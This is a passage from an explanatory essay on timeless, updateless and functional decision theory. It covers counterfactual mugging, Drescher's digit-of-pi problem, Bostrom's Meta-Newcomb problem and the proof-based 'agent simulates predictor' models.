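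TDT was specified loosely enough that people disagreed about whether it gives the wrong answer in Counterfactual Mugging. In the November 2010 discussion *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, someone asks why nobody treats the problem as a decisive argument for UDT. One reply is that TDT is underspecified, and that Nesov thinks it can be set up by hand to pay, though others are sceptical. Another is that most people do regard the problem as a good argument for preferring UDT, but that discarding TDT would be premature without a formal account of where the two theories agree.

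A commenter in *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition* explains that a TDT agent will make any decision a UDT agent would if the modeller draws a suitable diagram by hand. The diagram would have to include the world where the coin landed tails, and the commenter concedes that it would then represent what the agent cares about rather than what is real. This is a large concession, because a modeller who has to add the missing world to get the agent to pay is doing what the theory was supposed to do.

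### Choosing before looking

Dai's solution in *Towards a New Decision Theory* was to skip the step where the agent updates her probabilities. She assigns a fixed weight to each program that might describe the world. After an observation, she finds every place where those programs run her decision procedure on that observation. She then works out how each program would turn out for each answer she might give, and picks the answer whose outcomes have the best weighted average.

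Dai works through the mugging with smaller stakes. The agent starts with $100. On heads, Omega asks for the $100, and on tails, Omega pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have handed over the money on heads.

- If she pays, she ends up with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050.
- If she refuses, she ends up with $100 in both cases.

So she pays. She learns from the word "heads" which of her answers Omega wants, but she still includes the tails world in the average. With these stakes, she should pay even if Omega is fallible, as long as paying raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

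Dai shows that an agent who never updates can still behave exactly as if she learned from experience. In his example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent has to state the probability that the next ball will be red. She gets a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Her best answer is 5/10 before the first draw and 4/9 after a red ball, the same as for someone who updates in the usual way. She finds the second answer by working out which response to the history "one red ball" gives the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. Orders that begin with a white ball don't affect this answer, because she never gives it in those cases. In the mugging, the tails world does affect her answer, because Omega's prediction there depends on what she would do after heads.

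Under the same procedure, the agent pays the driver, because he takes her to town only if her policy is to pay once there. With the transparent boxes, an agent who chooses her response to each observation separately still faces the trap described above. If she expects to take both boxes when she sees a full one, she has no reason to leave the $1,000 beside an empty one. Dai later revised UDT so that the agent chooses her responses to all possible observations together, which here means picking the best of the four policies in the table.

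In the FDT equation given earlier, the agent's observation x helps to identify which computation she is setting, but as in UDT, the equation does not condition her expected payoff on x. If P stands for the probabilities she held before she observed anything, an FDT agent also pays Omega.

Yudkowsky found UDT even stranger than his own theory. As he read it, the agent ignores every fact except which inputs her computation has received. If Omega imagines a universe that she would ordinarily call impossible, such as one where the third decimal digit of pi is 3, and acts on what she would do there, she gives weight to the copy of herself in that universe.

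### Drescher and the digit of pi

Drescher found a different problem with the way TDT handles observations. When he asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another, Yudkowsky replied that a computation D depends on a computation C if supposing that C has a particular output lets us draw new conclusions about D's output. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (Drescher 2010), Drescher argued that under this definition a TDT agent may believe that she controls the digits of pi.

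His example uses transparent boxes. The predictor picks a position very far along in the decimal expansion of pi and tells the agent which one it is. She can't work out the digit there, so she gives a 10% chance that it is zero. The predictor fills box B if exactly one of two statements is true:

- She would take only box B if she saw that it was full.
- The digit is zero.

She sees that box B is full, so she knows that exactly one of the statements is true. If she supposes that her computation returns "only B", the first is true and the digit is not zero. If she supposes that it returns "both", the first is false and the digit must be zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit therefore depends on her decision, even though its value is a fact about arithmetic. If she wants it to be zero strongly enough, she should take both boxes according to TDT.

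Drescher explains why this is a mistake by imagining many games with different players and different digits. All the players in the table take both boxes when B is empty, which is harmless because the predictor considers only what they do when B is full.

| | Would take only B from a full box | Would take both from a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the digit is zero | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that B is full | 90% | 10% |
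| Average winnings | $900,100 | $101,000 |

A reader objected that every two-boxer who sees a full box gets a zero, so an agent already looking at a full box can choose to join that lucky group. Drescher answered that if the agent were a two-boxer, the box would probably have been empty. The same reasoning leads the hitchhiker to pay, so someone who rejects it in the hitchhiker's case has no reason to accept it for the boxes.

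Yudkowsky agreed that he had left this part of the theory unfinished, and suggested two repairs. One was to draw a complete diagram of mathematics showing which facts make which others true. The other, which he preferred, was to distinguish what the agent learns by reasoning from what she learns by looking. She knows only from looking in the box that exactly one of the statements is true, and the contents of the box depend on both. The diagram should therefore have arrows to the box from both her decision and the digit. Changing her decision then changes the contents of the box but not the digit.

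He admitted that the rule looked ad hoc but thought it also solved another problem. Suppose Omega tells the agent that she and a stranger will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. The stranger might be a piece of paper with "defect" written on it, and Omega may have only simulated her and compared her choice with the paper. Cooperating would not change the writing on the paper, so under the new rule she defects. If she had instead examined the stranger's program and proved that it must give the same answer as hers, before knowing what that answer was, she could treat the two choices as linked.

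Drescher doubted that anyone could separate reasoning from observation. If an agent runs a theorem-proving program and reads the result on a screen, she has learned a mathematical fact by physical observation, and presumably she may use it. The predictor could also compute the history of the universe and tell her, as a mathematical result, that the universe's laws and starting conditions lead to a full box. She would then know what is in the box without looking. Drescher also asked why an agent who had a complete diagram of mathematics would need the rest of TDT, since she could look up what follows from each choice.

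The original rule let the agent infer too much, and a commenter proposed a similar repair, in which the agent may not infer one logical fact from another by way of a physical one. Another reader replied with a game in which this repair lets the agent infer too little. A hidden calculation gives a number E from 0 to 2, and a perfect predictor forecasts the player's choice C, also from 0 to 2. A screen shows E minus the predicted choice, and the prize is 10 to the power of E + C, with both the difference and the sum taken modulo 3. If the screen shows 0, the player can infer that E equals her own choice, so choosing 0 wins 1, choosing 1 wins 100 and choosing 2 wins 10. Whatever number the screen shows, she can win 100 by choosing one more than it, modulo 3. If she may not infer anything about E from the screen, each prize is equally likely whatever she chooses, and she averages 37.

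Dai wrote Drescher's problem as a program and gave the agent a bonus of $1,000,000,000 if the digit is zero. A UDT agent does not treat the full box as evidence about the digit when she compares policies, so the bonus adds an average of $100,000,000 to each. Without the bonus, taking only box B averages $900,100 and taking both boxes averages $101,000, so she takes only box B.

Drescher thought that this answer might depend on how Dai had written the program. Dai's version runs the same procedure twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. Someone else could describe the same physical events with a program in which the predictor runs a separate procedure that happens to behave identically. If the agent then imagined changing her own output, the prediction would stay the same, and she would take both boxes. A commenter replied that if two programs give different results for some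 output of the agent, the problem itself is underspecified. Drescher answered that the programs match on everything that actually happens and differ only on what would have happened if she had chosen otherwise, which is what a decision theory is supposed to tell her. He seems to be right. Choosing before looking stops the agent from drawing conclusions about her influence from seeing a full box, but it doesn't tell her what she influences. UDT assumes that this is already known, much as TDT assumes its diagram.

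Yudkowsky described a case in which he thought no theory could save the agent. She must pick red or green, and she hears that a simulation of her, given the same information, picked the wrong colour and was shot. Whichever colour she leans towards, she can infer that the other is right. Dai modelled a version in which Omega chooses the right colour independently of her and delivers the bad news only if its simulation of her would respond by picking the wrong colour. Her best policy is to name the same colour whether or not she hears the news. She then survives if that colour is the right one, but any agent who hears the news will die.

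### The case for refusing to pay

Once the agent in the counterfactual mugging knows that she has lost the toss, there is a strong case for refusing. The bet, which had an expected value of $499,500, is over, and she is certain not to get the million. Paying would leave her $1,000 poorer and benefit nobody she cares about.

Yudkowsky's best argument against causal decision theorists doesn't work here. In the case of an exact copy, he could object that Bob imagined one computation returning two results. An agent who refuses Omega doesn't imagine this. Omega asks everyone for money when the coin lands heads, so her refusal is consistent with everything she knows, even if Omega never makes mistakes. Comparing wealth also favors refusing among the people Omega asks, since those who refuse are all $1,000 richer than those who pay. A defender of paying has to count the people who won the toss as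 well, and the two sides disagree about whether to count them.

The argument from self-modification covers only some cases. An agent who expects to meet Omega next week has good reason to bind herself to pay, and even a causal agent would do it. But as Yudkowsky points out, a causal agent who rewrites herself at 7 a.m. will make arrangements only for predictions that her new code can affect. If a predictor studied her at 6 a.m., she sees no benefit in changing how she responds to it. So if Omega examined her long ago and she hears of the game only after losing, the argument shows that she might wish she had bound herself earlier, but not that she should pay now.

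She may have other reasons to pay. As in Newcomb's problem, she might be the predictor's simulation, in which case paying could earn the real agent a million dollars. And if the coin toss was a quantum event and every outcome happens in some branch of reality, the winner exists in another branch, and a generous loser may be willing to pay $1,000 so that the winner gets the million. Neither reason applies to a selfish agent who knows that she is real and that the coin landed the same way in every branch.

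Refusing looks worse in a variant where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. Someone who always refuses gets nothing, while someone who always pays gains $9,900 either way. A TDT agent can pay in this variant if she recognises that she would reason the same way about either result and treats the two decisions as one. She can consistently pay here and refuse in the original game, because here she gains in the world she is actually in.

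Paying Omega also requires the agent to act on probabilities she no longer believes. Suppose she originally thought she was just as likely to meet a different being, which fines people $1,000,000 if it predicts that they would pay Omega after losing a toss. With suitable odds, the fines would cancel out the winnings, and the best policy would be to refuse. Once she has met Omega, she may be sure that the other being does not exist, but under UDT her choice would still depend on how likely she originally thought it was.

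## The predictor reasons from one level above the agent

A capable predictor can work out the agent's whole line of thought, including her thoughts about the predictor. Such a predictor reasons from "one level above" her, which can mean at least three things.

The simplest way for a predictor to reason from one level above the agent is to have more computing power. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes a case in which Yudkowsky makes the agent a computer program and gives Omega a copy of its source code and a more powerful computer. Omega can run the program to the end and see its output.

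"One level above" can also mean that the predictor reasons from stronger axioms, the statements from which a formal system starts. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about numbers is true, but PA cannot prove this about itself. Someone who reasons in ZFC can therefore vouch for the conclusions of someone who reasons in PA, but not the other way round.

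The third is access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer in general. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop. If the agent has a halting oracle, the predictor needs a stronger one, because a halting oracle can't do this for programs that consult a halting oracle.

A predictor can be above the agent in one of these respects and below her in another. In the formal model described below, the predictor has more computing power and the agent has stronger axioms.

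### Why there is no infinite regress

The predictor has to model an agent who is also reasoning about the predictor. If each tried to simulate the other in full, every simulation would contain another one and the process would never end.

A TDT agent avoids this because she does not simulate the predictor. She only needs to know how the prediction would vary with her output, which she can infer from the predictor's accuracy. She can then compare her two possible outputs in the usual way. Because of the surgery, she does not have to predict her own output or work out the prediction before she chooses.

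The predictor's model of her is also finite. It has to include her beliefs about the predictor, but these are just that the predictor is accurate, followed by two short calculations. Yudkowsky says the calculation in Parfit's hitchhiker is so simple that a driver could predict the agent just by knowing she follows TDT.

In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky invents an agent called Gloria to show how little the chooser has to do. Gloria knows what happens, on average, to agents who make each sort of decision, and she makes the sort with the best result. He suggests that she could be a short computer program that reads the problem from a small file. Her calculation doesn't include a belief that taking only box B would physically fill it, though a causal decision theorist watching her might suppose that it did.

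### Trying to outwit the predictor

An agent gains nothing by planning to take only box B until the predictor has finished its work and then switching to both boxes, because the predictor models the plan to switch too. It foresees that she will end up with both boxes and leaves box B empty, so she gets $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she averages $11,000, the same as if she had meant to take both boxes all along.

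Yudkowsky compares the trick to one used by a rabbi he knew, who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station. The rabbi thought this acceptable as long as he intended to buy petrol when he turned in and changed his mind afterwards. Newcomb's predictor forecasts what the agent finally does, whatever she resolved or pretended to resolve earlier. Yudkowsky counts anything she can control as part of her decision. If a seizure sometimes makes her press the wrong button, he treats the seizure as a chance event that comes after the decision, and she can't use it to cheat.

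A slower version of the trick uses reputation. Suppose the agent will face the same predictor five times. A causal decision theorist might take only box B in the first four rounds to build trust, then take both boxes in the fifth. If this worked perfectly, she would collect $5,001,000. But nothing comes after the fifth round, so she has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. The predictor can see this too, and will leave box B empty in that round whatever she does earlier. She then has no reason to build trust in the fourth round, and the predictor can also see that. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so she takes both boxes every time and gets $5,000 in total, while a TDT agent takes only box B each time and gets $5,000,000.

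The plan could succeed against a predictor that only extrapolated from past behaviour. It fails here because, as Yudkowsky puts it, the predictor anticipates an obvious thought. He adds that the argument still works if nobody knows the number of rounds, as long as everyone knows some upper limit, however large.

An agent can outwit a predictor that simulates her if she can tell whether she is in the simulation. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes this case among a range of predictors, from one that checks the agent's nationality to one that simulates her fully. Her best policy is to take only box B if she is simulated and both boxes if she is real, which pays $1,001,000. A TDT agent would do the same, because the two situations give her different inputs and so involve different computations, and the contents of box B depend only on the simulated one. The trick works because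 the predictor failed to hide or allow for something she can detect about its method. A predictor that modelled her thinking in full would notice the policy and predict that she takes both boxes.

### Choosing at random

Tossing a coin looks more promising, because even the agent doesn't know how it will land. Suppose she takes only box B with probability x. The predictor can work out x but not the result of the toss, so it fills box B with the same probability. She receives whatever is in box B in either case, which is worth 1,000,000x on average, and she also takes the $1,000 with probability 1 − x:

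Expected payoff = 1,000,000x + 1,000(1 − x)

Every percentage point she adds to x is worth $9,990, so she does best with x = 1, which means not randomising at all.

| Probability of taking only B | Chance that the prediction is right | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $1,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,500 |
| 90% | 82% | $900,100 |
| 100% | 100% | $1,000,000 |

If she decides by flipping a fair coin, the predictor can only guess, but she gets $499,500 less on average than if she always took only box B. The predictor's mistakes don't help her on balance, because she leaves the $1,000 behind and finds box B empty as often as she takes both boxes and finds the million.

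If the predictor can also foresee the toss, the agent gets $1,000,000 with probability x and $1,000 otherwise, so the formula for her average payoff is unchanged. Yudkowsky points out that a nearby physicist with good enough software might predict how a coin will land, so a coin that is random to the agent need not be random to a predictor one level above her.

The formula does depend on the predictor's rule. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal finds that randomising can help when the predictor bases its prediction on several simulations that randomise as the real player does. Suppose the predictor runs 101 simulations and goes by the majority, and the player takes only box B with 80% probability. The chance that most of the simulations take both boxes is less than one in a billion. The player almost always gets the million, and in a fifth of games she also takes the $1,000,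 for an average of about $1,000,200.

Neal thinks this refutes the idea that a real player and her simulations are one person who must make the same choice. It does show that they can act differently. But TDT only requires them to share the output of a computation, and that output can be a probability. If the player's computation returns "take only B with a probability of 80%", her simulations' computations return the same, even though the coins then land differently. A TDT agent who knew the predictor's rule would compare probabilities as well as acts and choose to randomise.

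Nozick's original description of the problem prevents this. If the predictor expects the agent to decide by a coin toss or anything similar, it leaves box B empty. Her expected payoff is then $1,000(1 − x). For a fair coin, that is $500, half of what she would get by taking both boxes.

Yudkowsky drops Nozick's rule because it makes the payoff depend on how the agent reaches her decision. Under the rule, an agent who takes only box B gets $1,000,000 if she decided by thinking about it, but nothing if she decided by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky instead assumes either that the agent has no coin or that the predictor can foresee how it will land. A TDT agent could cope with Nozick's rule anyway. She would consider "toss a coin" as one more possible output and reject it because it leads to an empty box.

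### An agent that proves what each choice would bring

In a formal model called "Agent Trusts Predictor", the agent proves that the predictor is reliable, whereas in the examples so far somebody told it so. The LessWrong contributor orthonormal wrote two posts on models of this kind, the second being *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* (2015).

The agent and the predictor are both computer programs, and the agent knows the source code of the whole setup, including its own. This proof-based agent searches for proofs of statements such as "if this program returns 'one-box', the payoff is $1,000,000" and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It uses a form of UDT, not TDT. It has no causal diagram and performs no surgery, so it must prove any link between its output and the prediction.

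The predictor searches through all proofs in PA, with no limit on their length.

- If it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, it fills box B.
- If it finds a proof that the agent two-boxes, or finds neither, it leaves box B empty.

The agent searches through proofs in ZFC, but only up to some large length N. It goes through them several times.

- It first looks for a proof that one of its acts would pay $1,001,000, then for $1,000,000, then for $1,000 and finally for $0.
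- As soon as it finds such a proof, it performs that act.
- If it finds none, it two-boxes.

So the predictor has the more powerful search and the agent has the stronger axioms. The argument that the agent one-boxes relies on a lemma:

**ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes.**

The lemma holds in one direction because ZFC can prove that PA is sound, so if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, the agent does one-box. It holds in the other direction because the agent's search has a limit and must end. PA can verify the result of any computation that ends, by writing out the steps one at a time, so if the agent one-boxes, PA can prove it. The proof of the lemma is short because it only has to establish that the agent will stop and that PA can check what it did, without going through the agent's steps. The proof's length grows roughly with the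 number of digits in N, so if N is large enough, the agent's search will reach the proof.

The rest of the argument takes five steps.

1. The predictor fills box B exactly when PA proves that the agent one-boxes. By the lemma, ZFC can prove that box B is full if and only if the agent one-boxes.
2. ZFC therefore has short proofs that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and that two-boxing pays $1,000.
3. The agent first looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000. Suppose it found one for two-boxing. It would two-box at once, and ZFC could verify this and conclude that the payoff was $1,001,000. But ZFC also proves that two-boxing pays $1,000, so it would contradict itself. The same goes for a proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000. If ZFC is consistent, the first search finds nothing.
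4. The agent next looks for a proof that some act pays $1,000,000. By the same reasoning, it cannot act on such a proof for two-boxing. It does find the proof for one-boxing from step 2, so it one-boxes.
5. The agent has now stopped, so PA can verify what it did. The predictor finds that proof and fills box B, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

The steps are in logical rather than chronological order. The predictor can fill the box before the agent starts, because what PA proves about a program does not depend on when anyone runs it. There is also no regress, because the agent never runs the predictor's search, which could be far longer than its own. It can instead prove in advance that the search will give the right answer.

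The order in which the agent looks for payoffs protects it from a common problem for proof-based agents. If an agent proved that it would not one-box, then by the principle of explosion it could also prove that it would get nothing by one-boxing, or any other amount. It might then reject one-boxing because of that proof, which would make its premise true. Some proof-based agents have a further safeguard called the chicken rule: before comparing payoffs, they look for a proof that they will not perform some act, and if they find one, they perform that act. If the axioms are sound, no such proof can exist, so the agent can't rule out any of its options before comparing them.

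The model partly answers the complaint that TDT needs somebody to draw the diagram, because the agent derives the link between its choice and the prediction from the two programs and some axioms. For this it needs a great deal of information, including the complete code of its world and a predictor whose reasoning it can prove to be sound. An agent facing a shrewd person or a rough statistical model would have nothing comparable to prove. The result also depends on which advantages each side has, since the agent two-boxes if it and the predictor swap proof systems and search limits.

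### Replacing the limits with oracles

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which credits its idea to Jessica Taylor, removes the limit on the agent's proof search. The agent can use a halting oracle to check whether ZFC proves a given statement, however long the proof, so the predictor has to be stronger too.

The predictor's extra strength comes from Π₁ statements, which are statements that every whole number has some property that can be checked number by number. "This program never stops" is an example, because it means that the program is still running after any number of steps. "PA is consistent" is another, because it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. The predictor reasons in PA+Π₁, which is PA with every true Π₁ statement added as an axiom. This is like doing arithmetic with access to a halting oracle. To find out what PA+Π₁ proves,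 the predictor needs a second-level oracle, which answers questions about systems that already have a halting oracle's answers built in.

The agent's choice depends on which of a few statements ZFC proves. "ZFC does not prove this statement" is a Π₁ statement, since it means that no number encodes such a proof. "The agent one-boxes" is therefore built from Π₁ statements using "and", "or" and "not". By the new lemma, ZFC can prove that any statement built this way is true if and only if PA+Π₁ proves it.

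The proof again has two halves. ZFC can prove that PA+Π₁ is sound, so whatever PA+Π₁ proves is true. Conversely, suppose the combination is true. Its truth may depend on some Π₁ statements being true and others being false. The true ones are axioms of PA+Π₁. For each false one, some number lacks the stated property, and PA+Π₁ can prove this by direct calculation. Given the lemma, the agent proves that one-boxing would pay $1,000,000, finds no proof of a higher payoff, and one-boxes.

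There are three versions of the model in all.

| Version | What the predictor searches | What the agent searches |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Proofs in weaker axioms, up to a much higher limit than the agent's | Proofs in stronger axioms, up to a limit |
| Mixed | All proofs in PA | Proofs in ZFC up to length N |
| Infinite | All proofs in PA+Π₁ | All proofs in ZFC |

The finite version is the most realistic. The infinite version has the cleanest proof, but nobody could build it, because no physical computer can implement a halting oracle. It is still useful because it shows that the agent's success in the mixed version does not depend on the arbitrary limit N.

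### A predictor of the predictor

In *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001) adds another level to Newcomb's problem. The boxes and prizes are the usual ones, but the agent does not know when the Predictor acts. It may already have predicted her choice and either filled box B or left it empty. Or it may be waiting to see what she takes, in which case it will put the million in box B only if she takes that box alone. Each happens about half the time.

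There is also a Metapredictor, with an excellent record of forecasting both the agent and the Predictor. It tells her that one of two things is true:

- She will take both boxes, and the Predictor will act after she chooses.
- She will take only box B, and the Predictor has already acted.

An agent who follows EDT takes only box B. She reasons that if she takes both boxes, the Predictor will have predicted this and left box B empty, so she will get $1,000, but if she takes only box B, the Predictor will have filled it and she will get $1,000,000.

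A follower of CDT has much more trouble. If she expects to take both boxes, she concludes that the Predictor is waiting. Her choice will then cause box B to be full or empty, so she should take only box B. But if she expects to take only box B, she concludes that the Predictor has already acted. The contents are then fixed, so she should take both boxes. As Bostrom points out, each decision gives her a reason to make the other, and she can keep switching between them forever.

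Let r be her probability that she will take both boxes. After hearing the Metapredictor, r is also her probability that the Predictor is waiting. If she trusts both forecasters completely, the CDT values are:

Only box B: 1,000,000

Both boxes: 1,000r + 1,001,000(1 − r)

Taking only box B is better whenever r is above 0.001, and taking both is better whenever r is below it. So once she is almost sure that she will take only box B, CDT favors taking both. At exactly 0.001, the options are equally good. She gets $1,000,000 if she ends up taking only box B and $1,000 if she takes both.

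Her decision would have been easy without the Metapredictor, whose true information about her own choice makes her deliberate endlessly. With a 50% chance that the Predictor was waiting, whatever she intended to do, taking only box B would have been worth $499,000 more to her than taking both.

Orthodox CDT's advice can change as the agent makes up her mind. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that no plausible theory can avoid such instability without giving up Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Roughly, the principle says that if you would prefer one option whether or not some event occurs, you should prefer it when you don't know whether the event will occur. So a causal decision theorist cannot plausibly escape Bostrom's loop without giving up this principle.

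*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* traces CDT's difficulties with predictors to what a causal agent holds fixed when she compares her options. Suppose Omega runs its prediction program before she chooses, runs it again afterwards, and then looks at what she took. All three results should agree. The agent accepts that the two runs will match, but she holds both fixed and varies only what Omega sees when it looks. In Bostrom's problem, then, the Predictor's timing matters to her only as a sign of whether it looks at her act.

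Yudkowsky restates the problem near the start of his 2010 paper and gives CDT's and EDT's answers. Under TDT's usual procedure, the agent chooses the output of her computation, and both an early forecast and a later observation of her act depend on that output. Whether the Predictor has already acted or is still waiting, she gets $1,000,000 if she sets the output to "only B", because the Predictor fills the box, and $1,000 if she sets it to "both boxes", because the box is empty. She therefore takes only box B, and her reasoning doesn't loop because she never needs to know when the Predictor acts.

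| Theory | Reasoning | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The best act depends on which act she expects to perform | Unstable | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| EDT | Taking only B is better news | Only B | $1,000,000 |
| TDT | Box B is full if her output is "only B", at either time | Only B | $1,000,000 |

The Metapredictor's announcement raises the same question as Drescher's puzzle about the digit of pi. The agent knows that her choice and the Predictor's timing are linked, and she must decide whether the timing would be different if she chose differently. Under the repair Yudkowsky preferred, it would not. She learned of the link from an announcement that depends on both her choice and the timing, so a different choice would have led to a different announcement. Suppose the Predictor's early forecasts are right 99% of the time and its observations are never wrong. If she holds the timing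 fixed at 50–50, taking only box B is worth $995,000 and taking both is worth $6,000. If she lets the timing change with her choice, the figures are $990,000 and $1,000. She takes only box B under either rule, whereas in Drescher's puzzle the choice of rule could reverse her decision.

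## The agent can work out the prediction

A predictor can be reliable even if it is much weaker than the agent. In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole calculation and learn the result before she chooses. It is usually called "agent simulates predictor", or ASP.

The predictor can't follow the agent's thinking step by step, but it can still predict her choice, just as someone who can't check a supercomputer's arithmetic can be confident that it will get a sum right. The predictor can reason in general terms that the agent will work out the prediction, regard the contents of box B as settled, and take both boxes for the extra $1,000. So it leaves box B empty. The agent works out that box B is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

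Another agent follows the same theory but has a slower computer. She cannot work out the prediction, so she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem. She takes only box B, the predictor foresees this, and she gets $1,000,000.

| The agent | Her choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT, with any amount of computing power | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Follows EDT or TDT and can't work out the prediction | Only B | $1,000,000 |
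| Follows EDT or TDT, works out the prediction and treats it as settled | Both boxes | $1,000 |

Having the faster computer loses its owner $999,000. If she knew what was coming, she would pay almost that much to get rid of it before the predictor examined her. Extra information normally can't hurt someone who is free to ignore it, but it hurts her here because the predictor foresees that she won't ignore it. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that an agent would have no reason to replace, and by that standard ASP is a serious problem for TDT.

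The problem is consistent, because the predictor expects her to take both boxes and she does. Some readers thought it contradicted itself, since the predictor is supposed to foresee her choice, while her simulation shows the same prediction whatever she chooses. Others argued that the simulation should make her more willing to take one box, because it gives her an unusually good reason to trust the predictor, and she still has to choose after running a program that describes her accurately. That is sensible advice for a person, but it doesn't explain how a formal theory would reach the same conclusion.

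A causal decision theorist can say that the stronger agent chooses correctly and just happens to face a predictor that rewards slow computers. *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem* (2010) argues that the usual arguments about Newcomb's problem are incomplete unless they consider how the predictor makes its prediction, and that considering this supports a form of CDT. Defenders of TDT want the agent to get the million, so ASP is harder for them to dismiss.

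### The formal version

Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong, formalised the problem in 2011. His model uses the same kinds of program as "Agent Trusts Predictor" but swaps their advantages, giving the predictor the stronger axioms and the agent the longer search.

- The predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to some length N, and fills box B only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes.
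- The agent searches all proofs in PA, of any length. It looks for payoffs in the same order as before, from $1,001,000 down to $0, and acts on the first proof it finds.

The predictor's search has a limit, so it must end, and PA can verify the search's result. PA therefore proves either that box B is full or that it is empty.

1. Suppose box B is full. PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof in its first search and two-boxes.
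2. Suppose box B is empty. PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and that one-boxing pays nothing. The agent finds no proof of a payoff of $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. If it did, it would act on the proof and receive less, so PA would have proved something false. It goes on to find the proof that two-boxing pays $1,000, and two-boxes.
3. The agent therefore two-boxes in either case. This argument is short, and ZFC can carry it out because ZFC can prove that PA is sound.
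4. The predictor finds the argument among its proofs and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

The predictor never runs the agent's search, which has no limit. It doesn't even need to know its own prediction, because the agent makes the same choice under either prediction.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* describes the same failure without the limit N. The agent has a second-level oracle for PA+Π₁, and the predictor has an ordinary halting oracle for ZFC. The predictor can prove that the agent two-boxes whether the prediction is one-boxing or two-boxing, so it leaves the box empty again.

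Two-boxing may be reasonable for the agent because it cannot prove that the predictor is reliable. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so for all the agent can prove, the predictor might be using contradictory axioms and might "prove" that the agent one-boxes while it takes both boxes. This defense would not work for a person who knows from a long record that the predictor is accurate. Even for the agent, the reasoning is worrying. If the agent were merely unsure about the predictor, we would expect it to prove nothing definite about what one-boxing pays. Instead it proves that one-boxing pays $0, which is true only because the predictor foresaw that it would two-box.

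Replacing the proofs with probabilities may not help. An agent could then think that the predictor's axioms are probably consistent without having to prove it. But if the agent is almost certain that it will one-box, it may regard two-boxing as a sign that the predictor has made a mistake. It would then expect the box to be full if it two-boxed, and so would two-box. Someone who designed such an algorithm conceded that he had no proof that it avoided this problem, and thought it might behave sensibly only if the agent did not trust itself too much.

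### Where timeless decision theory goes wrong

In TDT's diagram of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision to the prediction. If the agent kept that arrow after working out the prediction, she would still take only box B. She would suppose that her computation returned "only B", recompute the prediction, and conclude that box B would be full. Parfit's hitchhiker pays after reaching town for the same reason.

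Treating ASP like the transparent-box problem gives the same answer, since in both the agent knows what is in box B before she chooses. She picks a response to each possible prediction. If she always takes only box B, she gets $1,000,000. If she takes both boxes when the predictor predicts one-boxing, and only box B when it predicts two-boxing, the prediction is always wrong. Let y be the chance that the predictor fills box B for an agent with this contrary policy. The policy is then worth $1,001,000 × y on average, so it beats always taking only box B when y is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. For any smaller y, she should take only box B, whichever prediction she works out.

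The modeller has to draw the arrow, and TDT doesn't require the agent to keep it. A logical node stands for the result of a calculation that nobody has yet carried out. Once Yudkowsky's observer has multiplied 678 by 987, the product is a number she knows, and it doesn't vary with anything else. When the agent runs the predictor's calculation, the prediction likewise becomes a known number.

Yudkowsky's reply to Drescher's puzzle about the digit of pi makes this problem worse. His preferred repair lets the agent imagine changes to what she learned by looking, such as the contents of a transparent box, but requires her to hold fixed what she learned by reasoning. In ASP she learned the prediction by reasoning, so it seems she must hold it fixed and take both boxes. If she were allowed to imagine changing the prediction, Yudkowsky would need another way to stop her from imagining changes to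 the digits of pi.

Her payoff can therefore depend on the order in which she does her calculations. If she decides before she simulates the predictor, the prediction is still unknown and the arrow is still there, so she takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. If she simulates the predictor first, she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. TDT has no rule for which calculation comes first.

UDT doesn't do better, because it tells the agent to ignore only what she has observed when she compares policies. She therefore pays Omega in the counterfactual mugging even though she knows that she has lost the toss, but she still uses everything she can prove, including the prediction. Slepnev explained that in the formal versions of UDT available in 2011, the agent won't find a proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to expect one-boxing. The predictor could follow her reasoning only if it were short,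 and she doesn't know that she will use only a small part of her computing power.

A reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than some limit would get it only $1,000. The agent could then choose to rely on a shorter proof. The reply was that finding a long proof does no harm, but acting on one does, and that the agent had no way to find a proof and then ignore it.

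Another reader proposed something close to a version of TDT in code. The agent first tries to prove that its own output equals the predictor's. If it succeeds, it substitutes each possible choice for both outputs in turn and picks the one that pays most. This would get the million if the agent found the right proof. Slepnev replied that it resembled an earlier idea of his, where the agent looks for a formula that gives its payoff as a function of its choice, then picks the best choice. But "I get $1,000 whatever I do" is also a correct formula for an agent that two-boxes. If the agent finds that formula first, it has no reason to one-box, and by two-boxing it makes the formula correct. This can happen even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

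### Deciding before calculating

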